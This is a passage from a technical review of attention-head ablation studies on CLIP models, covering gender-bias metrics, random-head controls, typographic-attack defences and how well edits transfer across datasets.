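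Other researchers do present similar edits as repairs. *Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) uses labelled images to find "expert" heads for demographic information, then either sets their output to zero or replaces it with a demographic prototype. It reports less gender and ethnicity bias in classification and image search, with no loss of performance. Using the same prototype for everyone makes the choice of reference group explicit, whereas in mean ablation the reference depends on the make-up of the dataset.

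Earlier studies had already looked for the components behind demographic bias in this type of image encoder, although the audit is presented as the first to do so. In 2025, *Pruning the Paradox*, by Madasu, Lal and Howard, linked individual CLIP heads to social bias. The closer precedent is by Yeo and colleagues, who located gender heads in three CLIP models, including a ViT-L-14, ten months before the audit and ablated them to reduce bias in both job classification and image search.

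## Measuring gender bias in job classification and image search

Cramér's V, the measure in the FACET audit, detects any difference between the predictions for men and women, whether or not the predictions are right. Yeo and colleagues used two other measures when they tested LTC on pictures of people. For job classification, they compared CLIP's accuracy on men and on women, and for image search, they measured how unevenly the two genders appear among the top results.

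### The accuracy gap

For one occupation, the accuracy gap is the difference between the two accuracies, ignoring its sign:

gap = |accuracy on men − accuracy on women|

The overall figure is the average size of these gaps over all occupations. Suppose a model recognises 90% of male lawyers and 50% of female ones, and 60% of male legal secretaries and 80% of female ones. The gaps are 40 and 20 points, so the average is 30. If the signs were kept, the gaps would be +40 and −20, which partly cancel, and the average would be 10.

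A small gap doesn't mean that the classifier is any good. Here are two invented edits of the model that classifies lawyers.

| | Male lawyers recognised | Female lawyers recognised | Gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90% | 50% | 40 | 70% |
| Edit A | 85% | 75% | 10 | 80% |
| Edit B | 55% | 45% | 10 | 50% |

Both edits reduce the gap by 30 points. Edit A does this mostly by helping the model recognise more women, while edit B makes the model worse for everyone, and much worse for men. The gap alone doesn't show this difference, so it should always appear next to the accuracy for each gender.

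### Results on GenderBias-VL

GenderBias-VL contains artificially generated pictures of men and women working in each of 177 occupations. Yeo and colleagues picked 25 occupations at random (814 images) to locate the heads and tested on the other 152 (5,093 images). They paired each occupation with a related one held mostly by the opposite gender according to US labour statistics, such as pilot with flight attendant. This is a demanding test because the wrong answer is always one that the person's gender might suggest.

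LTC finds the gender heads by contrasting wrong and right answers, as it does on Waterbirds. It needs the correct occupation labels but no human gender labels. All three models identify the gender in these pictures with 99% accuracy, and using their predicted labels gives the same results. For knowledge injection, GPT-4o listed three visual differences between the two jobs in each pair.

The table gives the average gap in points for each model's ten most biased occupations, with the average over all occupations in brackets.

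| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 (16.3) | 54.7 (12.9) | 67.7 (15.2) |
| Ablation alone | 43.9 (10.9) | 43.7 (10.7) | 59.5 (12.4) |
| Injection alone | 18.2 (10.7) | 24.8 (10.3) | 30.3 (10.6) |
| Both | 10.0 (9.4) | 18.0 (9.8) | 27.4 (10.1) |
| Heads chosen by text label, ablation only | 42.2 (11.0) | 42.7 (10.2) | 57.8 (12.7) |

A gap of 74 points means that the unedited ViT-B-16 recognises, on average, at most 26% of the people of the disadvantaged gender in those ten occupations. The most biased occupations include lawyer, chief executive and security guard, all mostly male. CLIP recognises legal secretaries of both genders well, but it recognises male lawyers much more often than female ones.

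Deleting heads clearly helps, even though LTC found them using 25 occupations that are not in the test. But in the ten worst occupations, ablation reduces the gap by only 41% on ViT-B-16, 20% on ViT-L-14 and 12% on ViT-H-14. Choosing heads by their text labels works slightly better than LTC's ablation on these ten occupations in every model. As on Waterbirds, LTC's large advantage comes from injection.

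Injection can also correct answers here while leaving the model just as sensitive to the person's gender. Stronger evidence about the job can outweigh gender and close the gap, but if a blurred picture weakens that evidence, the model could again classify a female lawyer as a secretary.

The choice of the ten occupations also exaggerates the improvement. Yeo and colleagues chose the occupations where the unedited model had its largest gaps. Some of these gaps are probably large by chance, so almost any edit that changes many answers will tend to shrink them. Even applying both steps to random heads narrowed the gap in these occupations.

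Assuming that the ten are among the 152 test occupations, one can calculate the average gap for the other 142.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| Ablation alone | 8.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Both | 9.4 | 9.2 | 8.9 |

In these occupations, where bias is less extreme, ablation accounts for all or nearly all of the improvement. Adding injection makes the gap slightly larger on two models and slightly smaller on the third. Injection helps a great deal only where the model is most biased.

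Chance alone could explain the remaining gaps of about nine points. The test set has about 33 images per occupation, or about 17 per gender. If a model's true accuracy were 80% for both genders, two independent samples of 17 would still differ by about 11 points on average. At a true accuracy of 90%, they would differ by about eight. The effect of chance would be smaller if the images form matched pairs that differ in little besides gender. Either way, the average gap is unlikely to be zero even without bias, and one-point differences between methods mean little.

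Yeo and colleagues' tables report these gaps but not the accuracy for each gender, so the edits could resemble edit A or edit B from the example, or A in some occupations and B in others. In the FACET audit, ablation lowered accuracy for nurses but not overall.

### MaxSkew

Image search has no single correct answer for each picture, so it needs a different measure. Someone searches for "a photo of a doctor", and one counts the men and women among the first k results. MaxSkew compares the more common gender's share with the share it would have if all groups were equally represented:

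MaxSkew@k = max over groups g of ln(share of g in the top k / (1 / number of groups))

With two genders, the denominator is 1/2. The table shows some values for a search that returns ten images.

| Men and women in the top ten | Larger share | MaxSkew@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | ln(1.0) = 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.6 | ln(1.2) = 0.18 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | ln(1.4) = 0.34 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.7 | ln(1.4) = 0.34 |
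| 10 and 0 | 1.0 | ln(2.0) = 0.69 |

Yeo and colleagues multiply the values by 100, so seven men and three women would appear as 34. The third and fourth rows show that MaxSkew doesn't indicate which gender is over-represented. An edit that changed the results from seven men and three women to three men and seven women would leave it unchanged.

MaxSkew also doesn't measure whether the results match the query. A search engine that returned random pictures from a balanced collection would score close to zero for large k, so MaxSkew needs to be reported with a measure of search quality, just as the accuracy gap needs to be reported with accuracy. MaxSkew also depends on the collection's gender balance. If 60% of the pictures show men, random results would have a skew of about ln(1.2) = 0.18 even if the model had no bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* avoids this by sampling equal numbers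 of men and women before it measures CLIP's MaxSkew.

Yeo and colleagues report MaxSkew@10 for searches on GenderBias-VL. The first three columns of numbers cover each model's ten most biased occupations, and the last three cover all occupations.

| Model | Ten worst, unedited | Ten worst, heads removed by label | Ten worst, full LTC | All, unedited | All, heads removed by label | All, full LTC |
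|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 17.2 | 29.9 | 23.3 | 21.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 40.5 | 34.3 | 20.4 | 27.1 | 25.4 | 21.4 |
| ViT-H-14 | 36.1 | 33.4 | 24.5 | 28.3 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

A skew of 38.2 means that roughly seven of the top ten results show people of one gender, and a skew of 17.2 means roughly six. Removing heads by label helps on every model, though only a little on the largest.

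Even a search without gender bias would have an average MaxSkew well above zero. If each of the ten results were equally likely to show a man or a woman, an exact five-five split would occur only a quarter of the time, and the average MaxSkew would be 20.8. If the ten were drawn at random from 17 men and 17 women in the same job, the average would be 17.7. The full LTC method therefore brings the search results close to what an unbiased search would give, but the unedited models were not far from that level either, with averages between 27 and 30 over all occupations. A percentage reduction that treats zero as the unbiased level would understate how much of the excess LTC removes. To distinguish any remaining bias from chance, the benchmark would need more pictures per job and a larger k.

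### Searching for an "evil" person

FairFace is a set of face photographs annotated with gender, with no occupations to recognise. Yeo and colleagues had CLIP rank 10,954 of its images for prompts of the form "A photo of a [concept] person". The ten concepts were five pairs of opposites, such as good and evil, smart and dumb, and lawful and criminal. They ablated the gender heads they had found on GenderBias-VL, with no further selection. They left out injection because there are no classes to strengthen, so these results show the effect of ablation alone.

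| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Heads found by LTC | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |
| Heads chosen by text label | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Text embeddings edited instead | 23.8 | 21.4 | 17.8 |

The figures are for MaxSkew@1000, where chance adds only about 2.5 to the score for a balanced collection. The larger gender's share of the top thousand falls from about 68% to 59% on ViT-B-16 and from about 68% to 65% on ViT-L-14. It barely changes on ViT-H-14, which was less skewed to begin with.

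The drop on ViT-B-16 is good evidence that its gender heads matter well beyond the task used to identify them. That task used generated pictures of people at work, but removing the heads also changed the results of searching photos of real faces with words about character. LTC and the text labels gave identical results on the two smaller models, which suggests that both methods removed the same heads, or at least heads with the same effect. On ViT-L-14, removing heads has a weak effect, and editing the text embeddings reduces the skew more.

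A search for "evil" faces has no correct result, so we can't measure whether an edit made it more accurate. A lower skew means that the returned faces are more evenly divided between men and women. CLIP still ranks faces by how well they match the word "evil", which isn't legitimate even when the results are balanced by gender.

### The same gender head in two searches

The leading gender head that LTC finds in ViT-L-14 is L23H4, which also accounted for most of the effect when Yasser and colleagues removed four heads in the FACET audit. LTC found it by looking for heads that push the model towards wrong answers on generated pictures, while the audit compared average head contributions on real photographs with words for gender. The leading gender heads of the other two models are also in their last layers.

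| Model | Leading gender head | Some of its text labels | Leading head for the occupation | Some of its text labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | L11H4 | "Image with three people", "A photo of a woman" | L11H8 | "A laptop", "A shelf" |
| ViT-L-14 | L23H4 | "A photo of a woman", "A photo of a man" | L23H1 | "Intense athlete", "Antique historical artifact" |
| ViT-H-14 | L31H7 | "A photo of a woman", "A photo of a man" | L31H6 | "Evocative dance pose", "Picture with cars" |

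L23H4 is the strongest gender head under two selection methods and on two kinds of images, and its text labels are consistent with that result. The audit is therefore unlikely to have selected it only because of how thresholds were tuned. The audit's three weaker heads don't have this support, because Yeo and colleagues name only the leading gender head for each model. Both methods also measure only direct effects, so both could miss, for example, a head that passes gender information to later layers.

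Although both experiments point to the same head, a large part of the bias remains after ablation. On FACET, more than half of the V for doctors remained after ablating L23H4. On GenderBias-VL, ablation left about 80% of ViT-L-14's gap in the ten worst occupations. These figures aren't directly comparable because the measures and the jobs differ.

The heads that LTC strengthens also carry some gender information. Yeo and colleagues searched for the caption words that best match these heads. No gender words were in the top ten when they combined all of a model's strengthened heads, but some appeared for individual heads: "female" for L22H2 in ViT-L-14, and both "male" and "female" for L30H12 in ViT-H-14. Injection could therefore amplify some gender information along with the occupation. L22H2 is also the head that best identifies the background in Waterbirds. The background should not affect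 how a bird is classified, but it helps distinguish an office from a laundry, so a list of heads to delete is valid only for a particular task.

### Replacing a head's output with a prototype

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions*, by Gómez-Grabowska, Gonzàlez and Gomez Bigorda, presents such edits as a way to repair the model. Besides zero ablation, the researchers use demographic prototypes, which are fixed outputs that each represent a demographic group. They apply these edits only at the class token, because it gathers information from the whole image and directly produces the embedding. They claim to reduce bias "without compromising model performance".

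An invented example shows why the replacement value matters. A gender head adds 0.03 to the lead of "doctor" over "nurse" for men and subtracts 0.02 for women. Everything else adds 0.010 for a doctor and subtracts 0.015 for a nurse. The model predicts "doctor" when the total is positive.

| Output of the gender head | Male doctor | Female doctor | Male nurse | Female nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
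| Unedited | +0.040, right | −0.010, wrong | +0.015, wrong | −0.035, right |
| Zero | +0.010, right | +0.010, right | −0.015, right | −0.015, right |
| Average of men and women | +0.015, right | +0.015, right | −0.010, right | −0.010, right |
| Male prototype for everyone | +0.040, right | +0.040, right | +0.015, wrong | +0.015, wrong |
| Female prototype for everyone | −0.010, wrong | −0.010, wrong | −0.035, right | −0.035, right |

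All four edits remove exactly the same information and bring the accuracy gap to zero. The edits that use zero or the average each give four right answers, while those that use either prototype give only two. With the male prototype, the model calls every nurse a doctor. Someone who measured only the gap would rate all four edits as equally successful.

The claim that ablation preserves performance is compatible with Yasser and colleagues' view that ablation is only a diagnostic tool, because overall accuracy can stay the same while errors shift from one occupation to another. To count as a repair, an edit would have to preserve accuracy for each occupation and each gender, or at least cause only losses that the user knows about and accepts.

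Other work gives reasons to expect that removing heads will somewhat reduce performance. Madasu and colleagues say in their study's title that CLIP's most informative heads "enhance performance while amplifying bias". If the same head does both, deleting its whole output must also remove something useful. Zhang (2025), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, attributes the loss of performance in earlier debiasing methods to unequal changes in the image and text embeddings, and proposes removing bias from both together. Head removal changes only the image embeddings, so it may have the same problem. Zhang also argues for evaluating both the reduction in bias and how well images and texts still match.

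### Do the benchmarks measure gender?

A gender-bias score compares pictures of men with pictures of women, and those pictures usually differ in ways other than gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* tested how much this matters on four collections of real photographs, including FACET. Its researchers first trained classifiers to predict a person's gender from a single kind of information about each picture, using balanced data on which random guessing is 50% accurate. On FACET, the classifiers were 70.6% accurate using a list of the objects in the picture, 62.1% using the picture with the person blacked out, 57.0% using coarse colours and 49.9% using brightness.

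They then altered these features slightly and measured MaxSkew@1000 again. The sensitivity is the relative change in the score:

Δ = 100 × |original score − new score| / original score

The table gives Δ on FACET for the mildest version of each alteration.

| Alteration | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black out 10% of the objects | 21.9% | 17.8% | 16.5% |
| Blur the background | 9.9% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
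| Shift the colours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Change the brightness | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

The people in the pictures are the same before and after, and a check found that the alterations don't affect which gender human viewers see. The brightness row, which serves as a control, shows that altering the images doesn't by itself change the score much, so the changes in the first two rows are unlikely to be noise. On PHASE, another of the four collections, blurring the background changed the score of ViT-B/32 by 43.1%.

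For comparison, removing the gender heads lowered the FairFace skew by 46% on ViT-B-16, 13% on ViT-L-14 and 10% on ViT-H-14. Hiding a few objects can change a bias score on FACET by at least as much as the last two reductions, though this comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the object-hiding study did not test FairFace. The skew is measured on the same images before and after the heads are removed, so a difference in the backgrounds can't by itself produce the drop. But it can change what the drop means, because a head that responds to a tie or a handbag would look like a gender head in such a test.

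The study concludes that current scores reflect spurious features "rather than" actual gender bias, which goes too far. Some of the hidden objects, such as the stethoscope or the hard hat, make a job recognisable. Hiding them makes the search harder, and its results may depend more on gender or become more random. The score would then change even if the objects had nothing to do with gender. Since Δ ignores the sign of the change, it can't show which of these happened. The results do support the weaker conclusion that one cannot treat a bias score as a pure measure of the response to gender.

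Generated pictures such as those in GenderBias-VL could help isolate the effect of gender, because one can request the same scene with a man and with a woman. But according to the study, image generators add biases of their own. If a generator dressed female lawyers differently from male ones, the pictures would again differ in more than gender.

The study recommends reporting the sensitivity next to the bias. It describes a model with a bias of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10% as more reliably unbiased than one with a bias of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. It also suggests combining the two into one score, bias × (1 + αΔ), where Δ is the sensitivity and α is a weight the user chooses. With α = 1 and Δ written as a fraction, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the combined score reverses the study's ranking. The two rankings agree only if α is above 2, which is a good reason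 to report bias and sensitivity separately.

The same alterations would help test head removal. One could measure the skew with and without L23H4, first on the original photographs and then with the backgrounds blurred and some objects hidden. If removing the head lowered the skew by about the same amount each time, the head would be responding mainly to the people. If removing it no longer lowered the skew once the surroundings were hidden, the supposed gender head would be responding mainly to objects and scenery.

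## Testing whether the edit is specific and whether it carries over

An edit that has nothing to do with backgrounds or gender can still raise worst-group accuracy or shrink a gender gap. Removing any head shifts the boundary between classes a little, and *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* found that removing some heads even improves ordinary image search. To check that the choice of heads matters, researchers repeat the edit on randomly chosen heads as a random-head control. Gandelsman et al., Yeo et al., and Yasser et al. all ran one, but their controls differ so much that they test different things.

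### The best of five random trials

Gandelsman and colleagues ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the trial with the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The figures in brackets are the changes from the unedited model, in points.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five random trials | 52.3% (+6.7) | 57.7% (+10.0) | 37.0% (−0.2) |
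| Heads chosen by label | 57.5% (+11.9) | 72.9% (+25.2) | 43.3% (+6.1) |

On ViT-L-14, the label-based edit gained 25.2 points, while the best of five random trials gained 10. Comparing with the best trial is strict, since a typical random set does worse. If the labelled heads were no better than another random set, they would beat all five with probability 1/6. They did so on all three models, which would have probability 1/216 if the models are independent.

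But the best trial doesn't show what random removal usually does. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a best result of 57.7% for ViT-L-14 would be consistent with random removal having no average effect and a standard deviation of about 9 points, or with it helping by five points on average and a standard deviation of about 4. The paper doesn't report how many heads the annotators marked or which layers the random heads came from. If they came from all 384 heads of ViT-L-14, only one or two of the ten would usually be in the last four layers, where most of the direct effect is.

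A shift in the class boundary could explain the random result on ViT-L-14. The unedited model recognises 47.7% of landbirds on water and 66.2% of waterbirds on land. A shift in favour of "landbird" would raise the first figure and lower the second, and if the gain equalled the loss, they would meet at 57%. The label-based edit raised both figures, which a shift alone can't do. This is better evidence that the edit weakened the background cue than the comparison with random heads. Accuracies for all four groups in the random trials would show whether those trials did more than shift the boundary.

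### Ablating and strengthening random heads

As a control, Yeo and colleagues applied both steps of LTC to random heads, ablating some and strengthening others. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 (72.1) | 44.5 (72.3) | 50.3 (69.5) |
| Both steps, random heads | 36.9 (72.6) | 15.2 (57.6) | 43.1 (54.4) |
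| Both steps, chosen heads | 73.3 (74.6) | 74.6 (84.1) | 71.3 (74.9) |

The fall to 15.2% on ViT-L-14 may have little to do with ablation, so it may be weaker support for LTC's choice of heads than it appears. Injection may have strengthened a head that pushes pictures of water towards "waterbird", which would make the model depend more on the background. On ViT-B-16, worst-group accuracy fell by 12.8 points while the average rose slightly, so the edit made accuracy less even across groups without lowering it overall. On ViT-L-14, the average fell by 14.7 points. Landbirds on water make up 39% of the test images, so if they are still the worst group, their losses alone account for about 11 of those points.

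The control shows that strengthening the wrong heads does harm. Yeo and colleagues report no trial that only ablates random heads, so it is unclear whether that would have worked as well as ablating the chosen ones. They also don't report how many random draws they made or how much the results varied, so the 15.2% may come from one unlucky draw.

### Random edits shrink the largest gender gaps

On GenderBias-VL, the same control narrowed the gap between men and women in the ten most biased occupations. The table gives that gap in points. The figures in brackets are for the other 142 occupations, calculated as in the earlier comparison.

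| Edit | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 (12.2) | 54.7 (10.0) | 67.7 (11.5) |
| Ablation alone, chosen heads | 43.9 (8.6) | 43.7 (8.4) | 59.5 (9.1) |
| Both steps, random heads | 30.5 (10.9) | 35.3 (13.1) | 33.4 (13.7) |
| Both steps, chosen heads | 10.0 (9.4) | 18.0 (9.2) | 27.4 (8.9) |

In the ten worst occupations, applying both ablation and injection to random heads achieved 68% of the full LTC method's reduction in bias on ViT-B-16, 53% on ViT-L-14 and 85% on ViT-H-14. Most of what LTC appears to achieve in these occupations therefore doesn't depend on finding the right heads. Random heads with both steps also did better than chosen heads with ablation alone on every model, but this isn't a fair test of ablation because only the random version includes injection.

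The way the accuracy gap works helps explain this. Suppose that for pictures of lawyers, the score for "lawyer" minus the score for "legal secretary" follows a bell curve for each gender, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1.5 for men and −0.5 for women. The model labels a picture "lawyer" when this difference is above zero. An edit then adds the same constant to every difference.

| Constant added | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
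|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% | 62 points |
| +1.5 | 99.9% | 84% | 16 points |
| −1.5 | 50% | 2% | 48 points |

Both edits shrink the gap, although men's average lead is still 2 higher than women's. The gap is largest when the class boundary falls between the two genders, so moving the boundary far enough in either direction shrinks the gap. The ten occupations with the largest gaps are mostly ones where the boundary already lies between the genders. In other occupations, the same shift can move the boundary between the genders and widen the gap. The random edit widened the average gap in the other 142 occupations on ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14.

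A smaller gap in the worst occupations is therefore weak evidence that an edit has removed gender information. Ablating the chosen heads narrowed the gap in the other 142 occupations on all three models, which is better evidence. A more direct measure would be the difference between men's and women's average leads, which a constant shift can't change.

### Ten random draws from the same layers

Yasser and colleagues designed the most informative of the three controls. They drew ten random sets of heads matched by layer to their four gender heads, with two heads from layer 21, one from layer 22 and one from layer 23. They mean-ablated each set and reported the mean and standard deviation across the ten. They did the same for the three age heads.

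| Edit | Cramér's V | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, unedited | 0.381 | 64.30% |
| Gender, four chosen heads | 0.362 | 64.72% |
| Gender, four random heads | 0.381 ± 0.002 | 64.16% ± 0.27 |
| Age, unedited | 0.224 | 64.30% |
| Age, three chosen heads | 0.222 | 64.50% |
| Age, three random heads | 0.226 ± 0.001 | 63.87% ± 0.45 |

The result for the gender heads is more than nine standard deviations below the random mean. Yasser and colleagues chose their thresholds by trying 2,400 settings on the same images, but this is unlikely to explain the difference. The best of 2,400 draws from a normal distribution is about 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. Here that would lower V by 0.007, while they observed a drop of 0.019.

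That calculation assumes that no random set contained L23H4, the head behind most of the effect. Each random set included one of the 16 heads in layer 23, so there was a 48% chance that at least one of the ten sets contained L23H4, unless Yasser and colleagues excluded the chosen heads from the draw. The small spread suggests that none did, since a set with L23H4 would have made the results vary much more.

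Removing the chosen age heads also has a different effect from removing random ones, by about four standard deviations, though rounding makes that figure imprecise. But it lowered V by only 0.002, which is too little to matter. A random-head control tests whether an effect depends on the choice of heads, so an edit can pass even if its effect is too small to be useful. The gender edit's accuracy gain is less certain, at about two standard deviations above the random mean.

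Yasser and colleagues report results from the random control only for the whole collection. They report no separate random control for their most striking finding, that removing L23H4 nearly doubles the share of female doctors the model recognises.

### What a sound control would include

These three attempts suggest how to design a better control:

1. Draw the same number of heads from the same layers, leaving out the chosen heads.
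2. Apply the same operation with the same averages. If the method both ablates and strengthens heads, randomise each step separately.
3. Report the full distribution of results for every group, including the average accuracy.
4. If the chosen heads came from a search that used the bias measure, run an equally extensive search on random sets.

The number of draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of n random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the probability of a result this good by chance is roughly (b + 1)/(n + 1). The lowest possible value is about 17% with five draws, 9% with ten, and 1% with 99. More draws take little extra compute once the head contributions are stored. For the four gender heads, there are 91 × 15 × 15 = 20,475 possible random sets once the chosen heads are excluded. For L23H14, the head that LTC removes from ViT-L-14 on Waterbirds, one could test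 all 15 other heads in its layer.

Matching the layers may not be enough, because heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how much they affect the class scores. Methods such as LTC look for heads with large effects, and removing such a head will change many answers whatever it encodes, while removing a random head may change almost none. A stricter control would remove other heads whose contributions to the class lead vary about as much across images as those of the selected heads. If removing the selected heads still worked better, the reason would have to be what they encode.

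### Images without the cue

Researchers can also keep the heads fixed and vary the images. An edit that removes a spurious cue should change the answers on images that contain the cue and leave most other answers unchanged.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an edit that failed the specificity test. The model was a vision transformer that classifies chest X-rays, where annotations on the image can act as a spurious cue. The researchers zeroed the output of three heads that seemed to respond to the annotations. On 200 images, removing one head changed 5% of the predictions, and removing all three changed 10%. But predictions changed for 11.7% of the normal images, so the rate among images with the cue must have been below the 10% average.

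The researchers conclude that the annotation signal is spread over more heads than their method could find. The results are consistent with that explanation, but also with the three heads carrying little of the signal. The researchers chose the heads by how concentrated their attention was, and a head can attend to a mark without using it for the diagnosis.

Misleading text makes a cleaner test because the same photograph can appear with and without it. In a typographic attack, someone adds a word to a picture, such as "toaster" across a photograph of a dog, so that CLIP reads the word and ignores the object. *Dyslexify* (2025) defends against this by ablating a set of attention heads. The researchers trained simple classifiers on every layer of several CLIP models to predict either the object or the written word. In models of all sizes, information about the word appeared abruptly in the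 second half of the layers. Attention layers added this information to the class token, while MLP layers removed or obscured it, so the researchers searched only the attention heads for the parts responsible.

Such heads could also have been found from their text labels. In ViT-L-14, the top five labels of head L22H8 all mention letters, such as "A photo with the letter V". Removing such a head should help against typographic attacks, but it could make CLIP worse at recognising a shop by its sign or a book by its title.

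*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) compares editing the chosen heads with editing the same number of random heads in each layer. A larger vision-language model answered 3,166 multiple-choice questions about attacked images. On the easy and medium versions of the test, the two edits differed by at most five correct answers. On the hard version, the chosen edit gave 28 more correct answers than the random one, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. The random edit also made attacks on the hard version succeed slightly more often, while the chosen edit made them succeed less often. On ordinary images, the chosen edit lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and the random edit by 0.44.

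The gain over the unedited model was only about one point, and the researchers explicitly don't claim that their heads are better than random ones in this larger model. They drew only one random set, so even the difference on the hard version could be due to that draw. Without this comparison, the improvement on the easy and medium versions might have seemed to show that they had found the right heads.

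### Heads with consistent labels also do useful work

Choosing heads by their labels favours heads with a clear role, which may also matter most to CLIP's performance on other tasks. Madasu and colleagues studied this with a concept-consistency score, which measures how well a head's text labels agree with one another.

ChatGPT names the concept shared by a head's top five TextSpan labels, after being shown five examples that people labelled. Three other language models then judge whether each label fits the concept. The score is the number of labels that all three accept, from 0 to 5. The ViT-L-14 head L23H5, with labels such as "Flowing water bodies" and "A meadow", scores 5 for "nature". To check the models' judgments, one author rated 100 labels by hand. Agreement was high, with a kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

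Madasu and colleagues then "soft-pruned" heads by setting their attention weights to zero, so they contribute nothing. They compared heads that scored 5 with heads that scored 0 or 1. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The head counts are calculated from the paper's score distributions.

| Test | ViT-B-16, unedited | 13 consistent heads removed | 6 inconsistent heads removed | ViT-L-14, unedited | 21 consistent heads removed | 3 inconsistent heads removed |
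|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 82.8 | 78.9 | 75.4 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 76.9 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 86.6 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 90.4 |
| Country-211 (where a photo was taken) | 20.5 | 7.5 | 16.9 | 26.4 | 16.4 | 25.7 |
| Oxford-Pets (breeds) | 65.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | 54.1 | 56.1 | 57.2 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photos) | 38.0 | 25.3 | 27.4 | 53.8 | 42.4 | 52.9 |
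| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions) | 80.6 | 66.3 | 71.7 | 87.1 | 82.2 | 86.9 |

Removing the consistent heads usually lowers accuracy more, but there are two to seven times as many of them as inconsistent heads. Per head, the difference on ViT-B-16 is often small or reversed. On CIFAR-10, removing the six inconsistent heads lowers accuracy by 7.4 points, nearly twice as much as removing the 13 consistent ones. On Oxford-Pets, both edits make ViT-L-14 more accurate.

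The paper's random-head control is more convincing because it removes as many heads as the consistent set contains. Removing random heads reduced accuracy much less, averaged over five draws, than removing the consistent heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Madasu and colleagues excluded the consistent heads from the draws but don't specify whether they matched the random heads to the consistent ones by layer.

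They also removed heads for one concept at a time. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, removing the heads labelled as locations lowered accuracy on Country-211 from 22.8% to 14.1%, while removing heads for unrelated concepts made little difference. The labels therefore identify heads that carry information about places. Removing location heads to improve a bird classifier could also reduce the model's accuracy at recognising countries by more than a third. Gandelsman and colleagues measured the effect of their edit only on Waterbirds, where the task doesn't require knowing the location. It makes sense to use the edited embeddings only for the bird classifier and keep the originals for everything else.

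### Do the same heads amplify social bias?

Madasu and colleagues also claim that the most consistent heads are the main source of social bias. In the abstract of the published paper, they write that they "prove" these heads learn correlations that amplify this bias. They searched FairFace for 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew among the top 900 faces, before and after removing the consistent heads.

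| Model | Gender skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 41.2 → 41.1 | 61.8 → 60.5 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 21.4 → 21.0 | 49.2 → 48.3 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 40.2 → 38.2 | 64.6 → 55.6 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 43.6 → 43.1 | 59.2 → 56.7 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 34.7 → 32.2 | 59.3 → 59.8 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 43.0 → 39.2 | 61.9 → 55.6 |

Eleven of the twelve figures fall, but gender skew never falls by more than 9%, even though the edit removes up to a third of the heads in the last four layers. If these heads were the main source of gender bias, removing them should reduce the skew much more. The effect may be small because the edit can miss the leading gender head. In the LAION version of ViT-B-16, that head is L11H4, according to Yeo and colleagues. It isn't among the 13 heads with a perfect score of 5, and removing those 13 hardly changes the gender skew. In the LAION version of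 ViT-L-14, at least four of the five labels of the gender head L23H4 describe people, so it probably does score 5, and gender skew falls the most in that model.

The results also lack a random-head control for bias. MaxSkew can fall because a damaged model returns faces more randomly, and the accuracy losses show that removing the consistent heads damages the model. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random from the same layers, would show whether it matters that the heads are consistent.

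Madasu and colleagues report a larger effect on SocialCounterfactuals, a dataset that shows people of different races and genders in otherwise similar pictures. On OpenAI's ViT-B-32, the gender skew among the top four results falls by 70%, from 4.05 to 1.22. Both values are tiny, since a single search that returns three people of one gender and one of the other scores 40.5. The same figures would result if ten of about a hundred searches had such a split before the edit and three had it afterwards. A difference of seven searches is suggestive but weak evidence about which heads cause bias.

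The evidence indicates only that heads with consistent labels are often important for ordinary tasks and that some of them carry demographic information. It is still unclear whether a high consistency score makes a head more likely to amplify bias.

### From Waterbirds to real animal photographs

An edit that passes a good control on one dataset may not help on another. Removing the gender heads that Yeo and colleagues found using generated pictures also reduced skew on photographs of real faces, most clearly for ViT-B-16. To test transfer for backgrounds, they used CounterAnimal, a collection of real animal photographs. Its easy set shows animals in their usual habitats, such as polar bears on snow, and its hard set shows them in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. The animals belong to 45 ImageNet classes, but CLIP had to choose among all 1,000.

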